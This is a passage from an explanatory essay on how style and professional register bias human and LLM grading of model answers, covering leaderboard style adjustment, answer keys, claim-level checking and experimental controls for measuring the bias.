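The adjustment can remove credit that a model deserves. If X's longer answers win because they include an important warning, adjusting for length takes away some of the credit for that warning. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emoji and positive tone, acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

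None of these variables measures professional register. The plain and professional versions of the wrong answer about scurvy, which blame a lack of vitamin D, have ten words each and no headings, lists or bold text, so the adjustment would treat them as almost identical. A leaderboard could add counts of jargon and nominalisations, but the same problem would arise, because an expert answer may contain more jargon as a result of containing more information. Even a perfect adjustment for style would only show which answers people prefer. Voters who don't know what causes scurvy still couldn't tell that both answers are wrong.

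### Grading accuracy separately from style

An answer key gives the grader something to check besides the prose. Nagl reports that LLM judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions that the judges can answer themselves. In one comparison on German law exams, GPT-5's agreement with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law (1 is perfect) when it had a sample solution and a marking scheme. The same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, and GPT-4o had a key when it gave passing marks to the failed Polish judgments, so researchers still need to compare LLM judges' grades with human grades. A grader using a key can also penalise a sound legal argument that the key's author didn't foresee.

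Checking claims one by one prevents a good overall impression from hiding a false statement. LeMAJ, a system that Nagl describes, splits a legal answer into separate points and checks each against the source material. Its correctness scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.26 on one dataset and 0.70 on another, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for a judge that scored whole answers. Experts also agreed with each other more when they used the separate points. But a simple count of true claims treats a wrong dose and a wrong publication year as equally serious, and it misses omissions.

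Asking for a separate accuracy score takes less work, but it may not be enough when the graders are people. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately improved LLM judges' evaluations, especially of facts, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers'.

Experts are better placed to recognise errors, and researchers can hide which model or prompt produced each answer, but the graders still see its register. Experts also disagree with each other. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging evens out individual quirks, but it would not remove a preference for jargon that all the professors shared.

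Researchers can test for this bias by writing a plain and a professional version of each answer, with the same claims in both, and giving the two versions to different graders or to an LLM judge in separate queries. Suppose the graders mark 70% of the plain versions correct and 76% of the professional ones. Since the claims are the same, the 6-point difference comes from the grading. If the same graders then find that a professional prompt raises a model's accuracy by 8 points, most of that gain could come from their bias.

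Tests of LLM judges need one more control, because the judges sometimes change their verdict on an identical text. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of changed verdicts between those two runs from the rate after restyling. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts after restyling and 4% after a repeat, the new style accounts for about 5 percentage points.

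Rewriting both versions into a single register before grading would remove the visible difference, but it may alter the claims, as it did in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Someone has to compare the claims before and after, and blinded experts could do this for a sample. A perfect match may be impossible in law, where terms such as "consideration" have no plain equivalent.
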